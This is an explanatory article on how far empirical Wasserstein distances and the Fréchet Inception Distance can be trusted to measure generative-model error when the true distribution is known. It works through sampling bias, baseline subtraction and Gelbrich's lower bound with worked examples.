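# How far empirical Wasserstein distance and FID can be trusted as measures of generative-model error when the true distribution is known

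## What is measured when a model is compared with a known distribution?

A generative model is a program, almost always a neural network, that learns from examples to produce new items of the same kind, such as photographs or molecules. Many of these models start from random noise. In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) write such a model as a function g that turns a vector of noise Z into an output g(Z). New noise gives a new output, and some kinds of output are more likely than others. The *model distribution* describes which outputs the model can produce and how probable they are. It is fixed once training ends, even if no outputs have been generated yet.

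The *true distribution* is the one that the model should reproduce. For a generator of cat pictures, the example in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), it would cover all possible cat images, and nobody can write it down. This is the usual situation, which *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Strasman, 2026) describes as a finite collection of observations from an unknown distribution. A researcher can then compute a score for the model but has no correct value to check the score against.

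One can avoid this problem by choosing the true distribution oneself. In *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions*, Pierret and Galerne (2024) chose a Gaussian to study diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps. They concede that this has no practical use in itself, since anyone can simulate a Gaussian without a diffusion model, but in this setting the errors of the sampling procedure have exact values.

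### What "known" can mean

A researcher may have a formula for the distribution's density, which describes how concentrated probability is around each point. Strasman considers densities proportional to exp(−U(x)) for some function U. For example, U(x) = x²/2 gives the standard Gaussian N(0, 1), which has mean 0 and variance 1. When the density is known, the researcher doesn't need to learn the distribution, only to draw samples from it.

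Sometimes only the first two moments of the true distribution are known. These are the mean and the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the mean and covariance of the reference distribution are known exactly, while the other distribution is seen only through n independent samples. It also assumes that both distributions are Gaussian, so that the mean and covariance fully determine each one. Without that assumption, distributions with the same mean and covariance can still differ greatly. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) shows a true distribution in the plane beside two models of it. All three have the same mean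 and the same variance along each axis, but their shapes plainly differ.

Many scientific simulators provide neither a density nor moments. Bischoff and colleagues mention models of the voltage in a single nerve cell, which one can run but whose probabilities one cannot evaluate. Such a simulator can still produce unlimited fresh samples. *G-Sim* (2025), a paper on building simulators with the help of language models, runs the ground-truth simulator, typically 1,000 times from one starting state, and compares the results with samples from the learned simulator.

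Pierret and Galerne's trained model has two of these advantages. They define a Gaussian distribution over images whose covariance matches the correlations in a 256 × 256 colour photograph of a texture. The mean and covariance are known exactly. Drawing a new texture takes one convolution of the photograph with white noise, so they could give the network a new batch at each of its 1.3 million training steps. The distribution has no density over pixel values, because its images do not vary along at least two thirds of the independent directions in pixel space.

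An exact comparison requires knowing both the true distribution and the model distribution. When Pierret and Galerne use the exact formula for the denoising step, their model's outputs are Gaussian, like the true distribution, so they can calculate the error exactly. When a trained network is used for that step instead, the outputs no longer follow any formula. The error still has a definite value, but it has to be estimated from generated images.

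### Samples, bias and standard error

A *sample* here means a finite set of independent draws from a distribution. Its *empirical measure* is the distribution that puts probability 1/n on each of its n points. A *plug-in estimate* uses empirical measures in a formula that calls for full distributions. Berthet and colleagues define the usual sample-based scores this way.

An estimate changes from one sample to the next. Its *standard error* is the standard deviation of those changes over repeated samples. Its *bias* is the gap between its average over repeated samples and the quantity it should estimate. Take 100 draws from N(0, 1). Their average has a standard error of 0.1 and no bias. Now estimate the variance by averaging the squared deviations from the sample's own mean. The true value is 1, but over many repetitions this estimate averages 0.99, because the deviations start from a centre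 fitted to the same 100 points. The bias is −0.01. Repeating the experiment a thousand times and averaging the results makes the standard error about 32 times smaller and does nothing to the bias. (The cure in this case is to multiply by n/(n − 1), as Chen and colleagues do with their sample covariances.)

The main reason to work with a known distribution is that it lets us measure bias, which requires knowing the correct value. We can estimate the standard error without that value, by drawing several samples and looking at the spread of the estimates, but the spread doesn't show bias.

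When both samples come from the true distribution, the true distance is known to be zero, whatever the distribution looks like. The value a measure gives for two such samples is its *same-distribution baseline*. Bischoff and colleagues report this baseline alongside the model's value in their experiments, because the raw numbers are hard to interpret and different measures have different scales.

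### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

One way to measure how far apart two distributions are is to pair points from one with points from the other and average the squared distances between them. A *coupling* describes such a pairing as a joint distribution of two random variables X and Y, where X follows the first distribution and Y follows the second. The same two distributions have many couplings. For example, X and Y might be independent, or large values of X might go with large values of Y. The mean squared distance between X and Y depends on the coupling.

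The *2-Wasserstein distance*, W2, is the square root of the smallest mean squared distance that any coupling achieves:

W2(P, M)² = smallest value, over all couplings of P and M, of the average of ‖X − Y‖²

Bischoff and colleagues use the standard picture of the distributions as two piles of dirt, where the distance is the least effort needed to move one into the shape of the other. W2 is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It has the same units as the data, so multiplying every data value by ten also multiplies W2 by ten. A value of W2 therefore means little without knowing the scale of the data.

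A worked example shows how much the pairing matters. Let the true distribution be N(0, 1) and let the model distribution be N(0.5, 1.2²), so that the model's mean is too high by half a unit and its spread is too wide by a fifth. For two variables with means a and a′, standard deviations σ and σ′ and correlation r, the mean squared distance is

(a − a′)² + σ² + σ′² − 2σσ′r

Maurice Fréchet used this identity in a 1957 paper, which Wu (2026) translates in full in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*. The two distributions determine everything in it except r. In this example, it gives 2.69 − 2.4r. Independent pairing (r = 0) gives 2.69, and pairing the largest values of one distribution with the smallest of the other (r = −1) gives 5.09. Pairing low with low and high with high (r = 1) gives the smallest value, 0.29. This is squared W2, so W2 is about 0.54.

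On the number line this pairing in order is always the best one, for Gaussians and everything else. It leads to an explicit formula. Write Q(t) for the *quantile function* of a distribution, the value below which a fraction t of the probability lies, so that Q(0.5) is the median. Then

W2(P, M)² = ∫₀¹ (Q_P(t) − Q_M(t))² dt

In the example, if z is a quantile of N(0, 1), the model's quantile at the same level is 0.5 + 1.2z, so the gap is 0.5 + 0.2z. The gap is 0.5 at the median and about 0.89 at the 97.5th percentile, where z is 1.96. Squaring the gap and averaging over all levels gives 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, because z averages zero and z² averages one. The 0.25 comes from the error in the mean and the 0.04 from the error in the standard deviation.

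The same principle applies to samples. Suppose three draws from the true distribution give 0, 1 and −1, and three from the model give 2, −1 and 0.5. Sorting both lists and pairing them in order gives gaps of 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean squared gap, about 0.42, is the squared W2 between the two empirical measures. Pairing the draws in their original order would give a mean squared gap of about 3.42.

Points in more than one dimension have no order to sort by, so for two samples of N points each, a computer has to search for the one-to-one matching with the smallest total squared distance. According to Bischoff and colleagues, the Hungarian method finds this matching exactly in a number of steps that grows as N³. Sorting takes about N log N steps.

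### The Gaussian formula

For two Gaussians in any number of dimensions the search over couplings has a closed answer. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂,

W2² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ means the matrix square root, which gives the original matrix when multiplied by itself. In one dimension the trace term is (σ₁ − σ₂)², so the example again gives 0.25 + 0.04. When the two covariance matrices have the same principal axes, the trace term is the sum of (σ₁ − σ₂)² over those axes, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations along each axis. Pierret and Galerne calculate their exact errors in this form, one axis at a time.

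The same expression can also take the means and covariances of non-Gaussian distributions, and it then gives a lower bound on squared W2. Wu credits this result to a 1990 paper by Gelbrich. Below, "the Gaussian formula" means this expression applied to any two distributions, Gaussian or not.

### How FID works

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) applies the Gaussian formula to features that a neural network extracts from images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer et al., 2017) introduced it to evaluate GANs, an earlier family of image generators. The Inception Score, the usual score until then, did not use the statistics of real images.

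1. Generate a large set of images from the model. Heusel and colleagues used 50,000. The reference set in their experiments was the whole training dataset.
2. Feed every image in both sets to Inception-v3, a network that learned to classify photographs, and read off the 2,048 numbers in its last pooling layer, shortly before the classification itself. The network serves as a fixed *feature map*: it turns each image into one vector.
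3. For each set, compute the mean vector (2,048 numbers) and the covariance matrix (2,048 by 2,048, with about 2.1 million distinct entries).
4. Put the two means and two covariances into the Gaussian formula. The result is the FID, and lower is better.

Step 2 is needed because comparing images by their pixels works poorly. Bischoff and colleagues point out that a pixel-by-pixel distance would treat white dogs and black dogs as vastly different. The later layers of an image classifier respond more to features such as a dog's nose or an aeroplane's wing.

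Two distributions are equal when the averages of sufficiently many functions agree under both, but Heusel and colleagues compared only the first two moments, the mean and covariance, "for practical reasons". They treated the features as Gaussian because, among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy and so makes the fewest assumptions beyond those two moments. Berthet and colleagues add that the Gaussian approximation takes less computation and fewer samples than computing the Wasserstein distance directly.

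FID is a squared distance, which is easy to miss because Heusel and colleagues give the name to the distance d but print the formula for d². Later authors, including Chen and colleagues, define FID as the squared quantity. A fall in FID from 4 to 1 therefore means that the distance between the fitted Gaussians has halved, from 2 to 1. Squared distances can also violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distances of the two short steps add up to 2, while the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026) uses the square root of FID in a proof that needs the inequality.

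The feature map also makes a known distribution less useful for FID, where it serves mainly as an unlimited source of fresh images. Pierret and Galerne have the exact mean and covariance of their textures as pixels. But Inception is not a linear function, so the features of Gaussian images need not be Gaussian, and no simple formula gives their mean or covariance. One has to estimate them by generating textures and passing them through the network.

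Wu traces how FID got Fréchet's name. Fréchet's 1906 thesis defines a distance between curves, which is still what "Fréchet distance" means in computational geometry. His 1957 paper follows a proposal by Paul Lévy and defines a distance between probability distributions through couplings, with explicit formulas on the real line. In 1982, D. C. Dowson and B. V. Landau extended the calculation to multivariate Gaussians and called the result a Fréchet distance. Heusel and colleagues adopted the formula and the name, and noted that this distance is also known as Wasserstein-2.

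### Four quantities to keep apart

Papers on generative models report several numbers as the distance between a model and its target. The table lists the four that matter most here. Its last column uses the example above, with N(0, 1) as the true distribution, N(0.5, 1.2²) as the model, and the same two samples of three points. All values are squared distances.

| Quantity | What goes in | The question | Value in the example |
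|---|---|---|---|
| True W2 | Both full distributions | How far is the model distribution from the true one? | 0.29 |
| W2 between samples | Two sets of points | How far apart are these particular points? | 0.42 |
| Gaussian formula with exact moments | Both exact means and covariances | How far apart are two Gaussians with these means and covariances? | 0.29 |
| FID from samples | Inception features of two sets of images | How far apart are the Gaussians fitted to the features of these particular images? | 0.50, using the numbers themselves as features |

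The true W2 is the error researchers usually want to know. In the example, the Gaussian formula with exact moments gives the same value only because both distributions are Gaussian. Drawing new samples changes neither value.

The other two values depend on which six points were drawn. W2 between samples is exact for those points but is a biased estimate of the true W2. Some researchers use it even when the true distribution has a simple formula. *Coupled Flow Matching* (2025), for example, has a standard Gaussian in the plane as its target, but its evaluation draws as many points from that Gaussian as the model produced and matches the two sets.

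FID from samples is the furthest from the true W2. It replaces images with features, the feature distribution with two moments, and exact moments with sample moments. Only the last replacement affects the 0.50 in the table, because the example has no feature map and both distributions are Gaussian. The two samples have means of 0 and 0.5 and, with the n/(n − 1) correction, standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, so the formula gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

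Papers do not always use these labels in the same way. Pierret and Galerne, for instance, report an "empirical Wasserstein distance" for their trained network that they compute with the Gaussian formula in pixel space, without matching points. They estimate the model's variances from generated images and assume that its principal axes are those of the true distribution.

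## Why does the Wasserstein distance computed from samples usually come out too large?

In the earlier example, with N(0, 1) as the true distribution and N(0.5, 1.2²) as the model, squared W2 is 0.29. With one draw from each distribution, only one pairing is possible, so the plug-in estimate averages 2.69, the expected squared distance between independent draws. The average falls to 1.54 with three draws from each, 0.79 with ten and about 0.36 with a hundred. (The two samples of three points used earlier gave 0.42 by chance.) As the samples grow, the average approaches 0.29 from above without reaching it.

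### The proof

Suppose we repeat the experiment many times. Each time, we draw n points from the true distribution P and n from the model distribution M, and match them so that the mean squared distance between pairs is as small as possible. This minimum is the plug-in estimate of squared W2. If we pool the pairs from all the repetitions, the first members follow P and the second follow M, so the pool is a coupling of P and M. Its mean squared distance is the average of the plug-in estimates. Squared W2 is the smallest mean squared distance over all couplings, so the average estimate cannot be smaller than squared W2.

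The textbook version of this argument has three steps. Squared W2 is *jointly convex*, which means that for any weight λ between 0 and 1

W2(λP₁ + (1 − λ)P₂, λM₁ + (1 − λ)M₂)² ≤ λ W2(P₁, M₁)² + (1 − λ) W2(P₂, M₂)²

To see why, take the best coupling of P₁ with M₁ and the best coupling of P₂ with M₂, and mix them in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. The result is a coupling of the two mixtures, its cost is the right-hand side, and a better one may exist. Next, the average of the empirical measure P̂ over repeated samples is P, because the expected share of sample points in any region equals the region's probability. Finally, Jensen's inequality states that the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. Together these give

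E[W2(P̂, M̂)²] ≥ W2(P, M)²

where E means the average over repeated samples.

W2 is a minimum over couplings, but the usual expectation that a minimum chosen after seeing the data will be too low does not apply here, because each new pair of samples brings a new set of couplings to search. *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples* (Papp and Sherlock, 2022) gives a different proof that makes the direction of the bias easier to see. It uses the dual form of the problem, in which squared W2 is the largest value of the average of φ(X) minus the average of ψ(Y), over all pairs of functions with φ(x) − ψ(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖². For any fixed pair of functions, the sample averages are unbiased. The plug-in estimate uses whichever pair gives the largest difference on the sampled points, so it overfits to them and comes out too high. The proof does not require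 equal sample sizes or independent samples.

Knowing P exactly does not remove the bias. The same argument works with P in place of P̂, since M̂ still averages to M and squared W2 is still convex. The remaining bias is known precisely in one case, where a sample of size n from N(0, 1) is compared with N(0, 1) itself, so the true distance is zero. Berthet and Fort (2020) proved in *Exact Rate of Convergence of the Mean Wasserstein Distance* that the average squared W2 in this case behaves like (log log n)/n for large n. The log log n factor comes from the tails, where sample quantiles vary most. At n = 1,000, the average squared W2 is about 0.003.

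Sampling both distributions instead of one doubles this value in the limit of large n. Berthet and Fort state that the doubling is exact for every n, but it fails for small samples. With a single draw, the average is 2 whether that draw is compared with a second draw or with the exact Gaussian.

In one dimension, the bias is rarely a problem. Berthet and Fort also quote a formula for the random variation of the estimate when the two Gaussians differ. For our example, it gives a standard error of about 0.05 at n = 1,000, while the bias is below 0.01. In many dimensions, the bias is larger than the random variation.

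### How slowly the bias shrinks

Suppose the true distribution is uniform on a cube of side 1 in d dimensions, and the model matches it exactly. Each of n sample points accounts for a volume of 1/n, which is a small cube of side n^(−1/d). A typical location is therefore about n^(−1/d) from the nearest sample point, and probability at that location has to move at least that far. In ten dimensions with 1,000 points, balls of radius 0.42 around the sample points have a combined volume of less than half the cube's, so more than half the probability has to move farther than 0.42, even though the true distance is zero.

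Squaring gives the rate n^(−2/d) for squared W2. Papp and Sherlock state this rate for d ≥ 5 and credit it to *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence*, by Chizat, Roussillon and colleagues, and to a paper by Niles-Weed and Rigollet. Halving an error that shrinks at this rate requires 2^(d/2) times as many samples.

| Dimension d | Factor by which the sample must grow to halve the bias of squared W2 |
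|---|---|
| 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 |
| 50 | about 33.6 million |

Computing time makes this worse, because exact matching takes about 33,000 times as many steps for 32 times as many points. Papp and Sherlock stopped at 1,000 points per sample in their experiments for this reason.

The rate is also *minimax* when one assumes nothing more about the distributions. This means that for any estimator, there are distributions for which its average error is at least some constant times n^(−2/d), so a better general-purpose estimator will not fix the problem. Stronger assumptions can allow faster rates. If the densities are smooth, one can smooth the samples before comparing them. *Plugin estimation of smooth optimal transport maps* (2024) proves faster rates for estimating the optimal map between two distributions when that map is smooth enough, using density estimates in place of the raw points.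 One can also switch to a related quantity whose rate doesn't depend on d, such as a distance averaged over one-dimensional slices.

The dimension d in these formulas can overstate how hard the distance is to estimate. Papp and Sherlock tested a 50-dimensional Gaussian target with a correlation parameter of 0.95 between adjacent coordinates. They ran 1,000 copies of a *Gibbs sampler*, an algorithm that approaches its target by repeatedly redrawing some coordinates given the others, and could calculate the exact squared distance at every step. Their estimate (a corrected version of the plug-in, described below) stayed close to the exact value after the first few steps. They attribute this to the target lying close to a surface of much lower dimension. The distance may be easier to estimate for image distributions for the same reason, but it isn't safe to assume so without checking the same-distribution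 baseline.

### Why repeated runs agree on a wrong value

In high dimensions, repeating the whole experiment with new samples hardly changes the answer, however wrong it is.

Take a perfect model in 100 dimensions, so that both distributions are N(0, I), where I is the identity matrix, and draw 1,000 points from each. For a matched pair,

‖X − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2X·Y

The first two terms average 100 each under any matching, so a good matching can lower the estimate only by making the inner products X·Y large. For a given X, the inner products with the 1,000 candidates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of ‖X‖, about 10. The largest of 1,000 standard Gaussian draws averages at most √(2 ln 1000), or 3.72. The matched inner products therefore average at most 37.2, even if several points could share one partner, and the plug-in estimate of squared W2 averages at least 200 − 74.3 = 125.7.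 The estimate of W2 itself averages at least 11.2, although the correct value is zero.

The estimate varies little between repeated runs. Shifting the points of one sample changes W2 by at most the root-mean-square shift. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality limits the variance of a function of Gaussian variables by how steeply the function can change, so the standard deviation of W2 is at most √(2/n) in any number of dimensions. Here that limit is 0.045. Ten runs of this experiment would give ten values above 11 that differ by a fraction of a percent.

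Bounded distributions behave similarly. If all the points lie in a set of diameter 1, replacing one point changes the plug-in estimate of squared W2 by at most 1/n, so the estimate's standard deviation stays below 1/√(2n). Going from a thousand points to a million reduces that limit by a factor of 32, but in 50 dimensions it reduces n^(−2/d) by only 24%.

The bias differs between models, so it can also change their ranking. Consider a second model in the 100-dimensional example that has collapsed completely and always produces the zero vector. Its true squared distance from N(0, I) is 100. Because all its points are identical, every matching gives the same total squared distance, and the plug-in estimate averages exactly 100. The perfect model scores at least 125.7. The empirical distance therefore ranks a model with no variety above a perfect one, and the calculation gives the same order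 with 250,000 points on each side. Using the exact true distribution instead of a sample from it doesn't help either, because the bound on the inner products still holds.

### When the estimate is too small

The convexity proof concerns the squared distance and its average. Both restrictions matter.

Taking the square root of squared W2 can make the estimate of W2 too small on average, rather than too large. Suppose the true distribution is 0 with probability 0.75 and 1 with probability 0.25, and the model always produces 0. A quarter of the probability has to move a distance of 1, so squared W2 is 0.25 and W2 is 0.5. With one draw from the true distribution, the estimated distance is 0 with probability 0.75 and 1 with probability 0.25. The estimates of W2 and squared W2 therefore both average 0.25, which is correct for squared W2 but half the true value of W2. Larger samples reduce the underestimate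 of W2 but don't remove it, because the square root of a fluctuating number averages less than the square root of its average.

The plug-in estimate cannot be too small on average when the true distance is zero, because no estimate can be negative. The pooling argument applies directly to the 1-Wasserstein distance, W1, which is the smallest mean distance (without squaring) over all couplings, so the plug-in estimate of W1 is never too small on average either.

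Even when the estimate is right on average, single runs can mislead. Suppose 99.9% of the true distribution is at 0 and 0.1% is at 100, and the model always produces 0. Squared W2 is then 0.001 × 100² = 10. A sample of 100 from the true distribution misses the small *mode*, or separate cluster of probability, at 100 with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The estimate is then 0. Most other samples give an estimate of 100, so the average over all samples is the correct 10. If a researcher runs the evaluation five times, there is a 61% chance that all five runs return exactly 0, and the researcher reports a perfect score with no spread.

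Knowing the true distribution exactly helps here, because an evaluation that uses the distribution itself, with its 0.1% at 100, returns 10 on every run. It doesn't help when the rare values come from the model instead. A model that produces nonsense once in a thousand outputs will look fine in most samples of 100, because sampling is the only way to learn about the model distribution.

### Subtracting the same-distribution baseline

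Since two samples of the true distribution have a positive distance between them, it is tempting to subtract that distance. Papp and Sherlock worked out when this is justified. Their estimator needs one sample M̂ from the model and two independent samples P̂ and P̂′ from the true distribution:

U = W2(M̂, P̂)² − W2(P̂′, P̂)²

If the model is perfect, the two terms have the same distribution and U fluctuates symmetrically around zero. If the model differs from the true distribution only by a shift of the mean, the average of U equals squared W2 exactly, at any sample size. Otherwise the result depends on which distribution is more spread out.

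The condition concerns the map that sends each point of one distribution to its partner in the other under the best coupling. This map is a *contraction* if it never increases the distance between two points. When the map from the model to the true distribution is a contraction, the model is more spread out, and Papp and Sherlock prove that the average of U is at least squared W2. When the map from the true distribution to the model is a contraction, the model is less spread out, and the average of U is at most squared W2. For two Gaussians, the first case holds if the model's variance is at least as large as the true variance in every direction, and the second holds if it is no larger in any direction. For other shapes, Papp and Sherlock expect that one usually cannot verify the condition.

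The second case is dangerous because subtracting the baseline removes more than the bias. The bias of the plug-in estimate depends on how spread out both distributions are, whereas the baseline uses two samples from the wider one. The collapsed model in 100 dimensions is the extreme example. Its plug-in estimate has no bias, so U is too low by the whole baseline and averages below −25, compared with 0 for a perfect model. This matters in practice because producing too little variety is a common failure in generative models.

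One can also subtract the distance between two samples of the *model*. When one distribution is more spread out than the other in the sense above, this gives the opposite bound, so the two corrected values bracket squared W2 on average. For the collapsed model, the distance between two samples is zero, and subtracting it leaves the correct value of 100.

Unfortunately, there may be no such ordering. Papp and Sherlock give an example in two dimensions, with N(0, I) as the true distribution and a model with a variance of 2 along one axis and 1/4 along the other. The squared distance is (√2 − 1)² + (1 − ½)², about 0.42. With n = 1, the calculation is short:

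- The plug-in estimate averages the sum of all four variances, 1 + 1 + 2 + ¼ = 4.25.
- Two draws from the true distribution give 4 on average. Subtracting this leaves 0.25.
- Two draws from the model give 4.5 on average. Subtracting this leaves −0.25.

Both corrected values are too low, and one of them is negative. The model is too wide in one direction and too narrow in the other, so neither condition holds.

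Papp and Sherlock also give a lower bound that needs no condition on the spread. It uses unsquared distances, L = W2(M̂, P̂) − W2(P̂′, P̂), and its average never exceeds the true distance W2(M, P). By the triangle inequality, L is at most W2(M̂, P̂′). The average of L does not depend on how M̂ and P̂′ are related, so we can draw their points in pairs from the best coupling of M and P, which makes the average of W2(M̂, P̂′) at most W2(M, P). The raw estimate W2(M̂, P̂) therefore exceeds the true distance, on average, by at most the average baseline W2(P̂′, P̂).

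### How well the correction works

Papp and Sherlock tested both estimators with N(0, I) as the true distribution and N(0, σ²I) as the model, so that U gives an upper bound. They used σ² of 1.1, 2 and 10, dimensions of 10 and 100, and samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 points, and repeated each setting 100 times. U had a far smaller error than the raw estimate when σ² was close to 1, but its relative error grew as the two distributions became more alike.

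The hardest case is 100 dimensions with σ² = 1.1, where squared W2 is 0.24. A sample from the model is a rescaled sample from N(0, I), so the inner-product argument above applies. At n = 1,000 it gives an average of 132 or more for the raw estimate and between 6.4 and 10 for U. The correction removes more than nine tenths of the excess, but the result is still over 25 times too large. An upper bound of 10 can be useful to someone who only needs to know that the error is below 20, but it gives little information about whether the model is nearly perfect.

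The lower bound, by contrast, came out too small. After squaring L to put it on the same scale, Papp and Sherlock found relative errors at n = 1,000 of 14% to 69% in ten dimensions and 37% to 71% in a hundred. The errors were largest where the two distributions were most alike.

A second experiment tested how much the condition on the spread matters. The true distribution had variances alternating between 1 and 4, and the model had the same variance σ² in every direction. The theory guarantees a lower bound at σ² = 1 and an upper bound at σ² = 4. In the simulations, U changed from too low to too high at around σ² = 2.5, where the total variances are equal. *Methodology and theory for unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo and alternatives* (Papp, 2025) revisits this experiment with a weaker condition, which holds for the upper bound when σ² is at least 2.87 and for the lower bound when σ² is at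 most 2.25. A larger total variance is not quite enough to guarantee an upper bound. With n = 1, the average of U can be calculated exactly, and it becomes an upper bound only when σ² reaches 2.78.

If M and P differ, the worst-case error of U still shrinks as n^(−2/d), the same rate as without the correction. But the average of U goes to zero as the model approaches the true distribution, while the average of the raw estimate does not at a fixed sample size. Random variation then becomes the main concern for good models, and Papp and Sherlock derive jackknife intervals for it. They also advise against taking the absolute value when U or L is negative. A negative value means either that noise dominates or that the model is too narrow, which readers of the results need to know.

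### Practice on analytic targets in 2026

The true distribution is most often known in research on *samplers*, models that learn to draw from a distribution given by a formula. In *A Unified Framework for Data-Free One-Step Sampling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, Wang and Yu (2026) train networks to turn noise into a sample in a single pass, using only the target's density up to a constant and no example draws. Their test targets are mixtures of Gaussians: 8 and 40 modes in the plane, an eight-dimensional mixture with unequal weights, and pairs of well-separated modes in 16 and 32 dimensions.

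Wang and Yu have the formula for each target, but they evaluate by comparing generated points with exact draws from the target. In two dimensions they report what they call exact W1, but only the matching between the two samples is exact, and the result is still a plug-in estimate of the distance between the distributions. Their plots of these results show 4,096 generated points in each panel.

| Target in the plane | Training objective | W1, mean ± standard deviation over 3 seeds |
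|---|---|---|
| 8 modes | Reverse KL | 0.259 ± 0.009 |
| 8 modes | Log-variance surrogate | 0.270 ± 0.014 |
| 40 modes | Reverse KL | 3.306 ± 0.293 |
| 40 modes | Log-variance surrogate | 4.543 ± 1.560 |

Wang and Yu rightly treat the difference on the 8-mode target as within the variation between seeds. But their table doesn't include the distance between two samples of the target, so a reader can't tell how much of the 0.26 would remain with a perfect sampler.

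When the target has separate modes, part of that baseline comes from the two samples having different numbers of points in each mode. Suppose a target has two equally likely, narrow modes 10 units apart, and we take 1,000 points from a perfect sampler and 1,000 reference points. The samples will usually split differently between the modes, so on average about 1.8% of the points have to cross the gap, which adds 0.18 to W1 and 1.8 to squared W2. Mixtures are also a poor fit for Papp and Sherlock's conditions. If the model gives one mode 51% of the probability and the target gives it 50%, the best coupling has to split a mode and send neighbouring points to opposite sides of the gap, whether we map from model to target or from target to model. Neither map is then a contraction, so U is not guaranteed to be a bound in either direction.

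For the targets in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, Wang and Yu estimate W2 with Sinkhorn's algorithm, a faster method that finds an approximate coupling by adding a penalty term. Papp and Sherlock point out that the penalised cost no longer converges to the true transport cost as the sample grows, so the faster method adds a second source of error. The sampling bias is also much larger here than in two dimensions. For a single standard Gaussian in 32 dimensions with 4,096 points in each sample, a perfect sampler has an average squared W2 of at least 17.8 under exact matching, by the inner-product argument. At the n^(−2/d) rate, halving the bias in 32 dimensions would take about 65,000 times as many points. Measuring the baseline would take far less computation, because Wang and Yu can already draw exact samples from every target and would need only one more set of reference points and one more run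 of the same algorithm.

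## When does the Gaussian formula behind FID understate the true distance?

The Gaussian formula uses only the mean and covariance matrix of each distribution. With exact moments, it has no sampling error and never exceeds squared W2, whereas the plug-in estimate tends to overstate it. The formula can give zero for two very different distributions if they have the same mean and covariance.

In one dimension, Fréchet's identity expresses the mean squared distance between X and Y in terms of their means, their standard deviations σ and σ′, and their correlation r. Only r depends on the coupling, and setting r = 1 gives the Gaussian formula. A correlation of 1 requires Y to be an increasing linear function of X, which is possible for two Gaussians but not for most other pairs of distributions. If ρ is the highest correlation that any coupling achieves, squared W2 exceeds the Gaussian formula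 by 2σσ′(1 − ρ).

### The proof

In several dimensions, the *cross-covariance* matrix C takes the place of the correlation. Its entry in row i and column j is the covariance between coordinate i of X and coordinate j of Y. Expanding the square gives

E‖X − Y‖² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr Σ₁ + Tr Σ₂ − 2 Tr C

for every coupling, so the best coupling is the one that makes Tr C largest. Some matrices C are impossible, because no weighted sum of the coordinates of X and Y can have a negative variance. In one dimension, this condition says that the correlation lies between −1 and 1. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) proves the bound by finding the best C that meets the condition, and the resulting minimum is the Gaussian formula. It can be lower than squared W2 because the search includes matrices that no coupling of the two actual distributions can produce.

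A more direct proof also gives the size of the gap. Suppose both covariance matrices are invertible, and define

K = (Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ and A = Σ₁^(−½) K Σ₁^(−½)

The matrix A is symmetric and has only positive eigenvalues. It also satisfies AΣ₁A = Σ₂, so applying A to a random vector with covariance Σ₁ produces one with covariance Σ₂. *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (2017) calls it the optimal transport map between the two matrices. Write x = X − μ₁ and y = Y − μ₂. For any values of x and y,

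‖A^½x − A^(−½)y‖² = xᵀAx + yᵀA⁻¹y − 2x·y

Now average both sides over a coupling. The first term on the right averages Tr(AΣ₁) and the second averages Tr(A⁻¹Σ₂), and both of these equal Tr K. The third averages −2 Tr C. Solving for Tr C and substituting it into the earlier expansion gives

E‖X − Y‖² = Gaussian formula + E‖A^½x − A^(−½)y‖²

The last term cannot be negative, so every coupling has a mean squared distance at least as large as the value of the Gaussian formula. This includes the best coupling, which proves Gelbrich's bound. The formula understates squared W2 by the smallest value of the last term over all couplings.

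*Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions* (Ansari and Rüschendorf, 2026) derives the same decomposition for a family of distributions described below, but the algebra uses only means and covariances. The bound is named after Gelbrich but may predate his 1990 paper. According to *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (Hamm and Korzeniowski, 2023), it already follows from Dowson and Landau's 1982 result, and Gelbrich's paper added more general conditions for equality.

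### When the formula is exact

The last term is zero only if y = Ax for every pair, so the Gaussian formula equals squared W2 exactly when applying A and then a shift turns the true distribution into the model distribution. Because A is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, it can only stretch or shrink along perpendicular axes. *Probabilistic frames and Wasserstein distances* (2025) proves a related result, that among all distributions with a prescribed matrix of second moments, the nearest one to a given distribution is unique and is the image of the given distribution under this kind of linear map.

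Two Gaussians always meet the condition, because a linear map of a Gaussian is Gaussian, and its mean and covariance determine it completely. Any distribution and a copy of it also meet the condition if the copy is shifted, or stretched by positive factors along perpendicular axes.

Gelbrich showed that equality also holds within one family of *elliptical* distributions. A sample from an elliptical distribution is a uniformly random direction multiplied by an independent random radius, then transformed by a fixed linear map and a shift. Two such distributions belong to the same family if their radii have the same distribution up to scale. Gaussians form one family, and uniform distributions on solid ellipsoids form another. When the true distribution and the model belong to different families, a linear map and a shift cannot turn one into the other, so mass also has to move inward or outward.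 *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) likewise notes that the covariance term is not the whole transport cost when the radial profiles differ.

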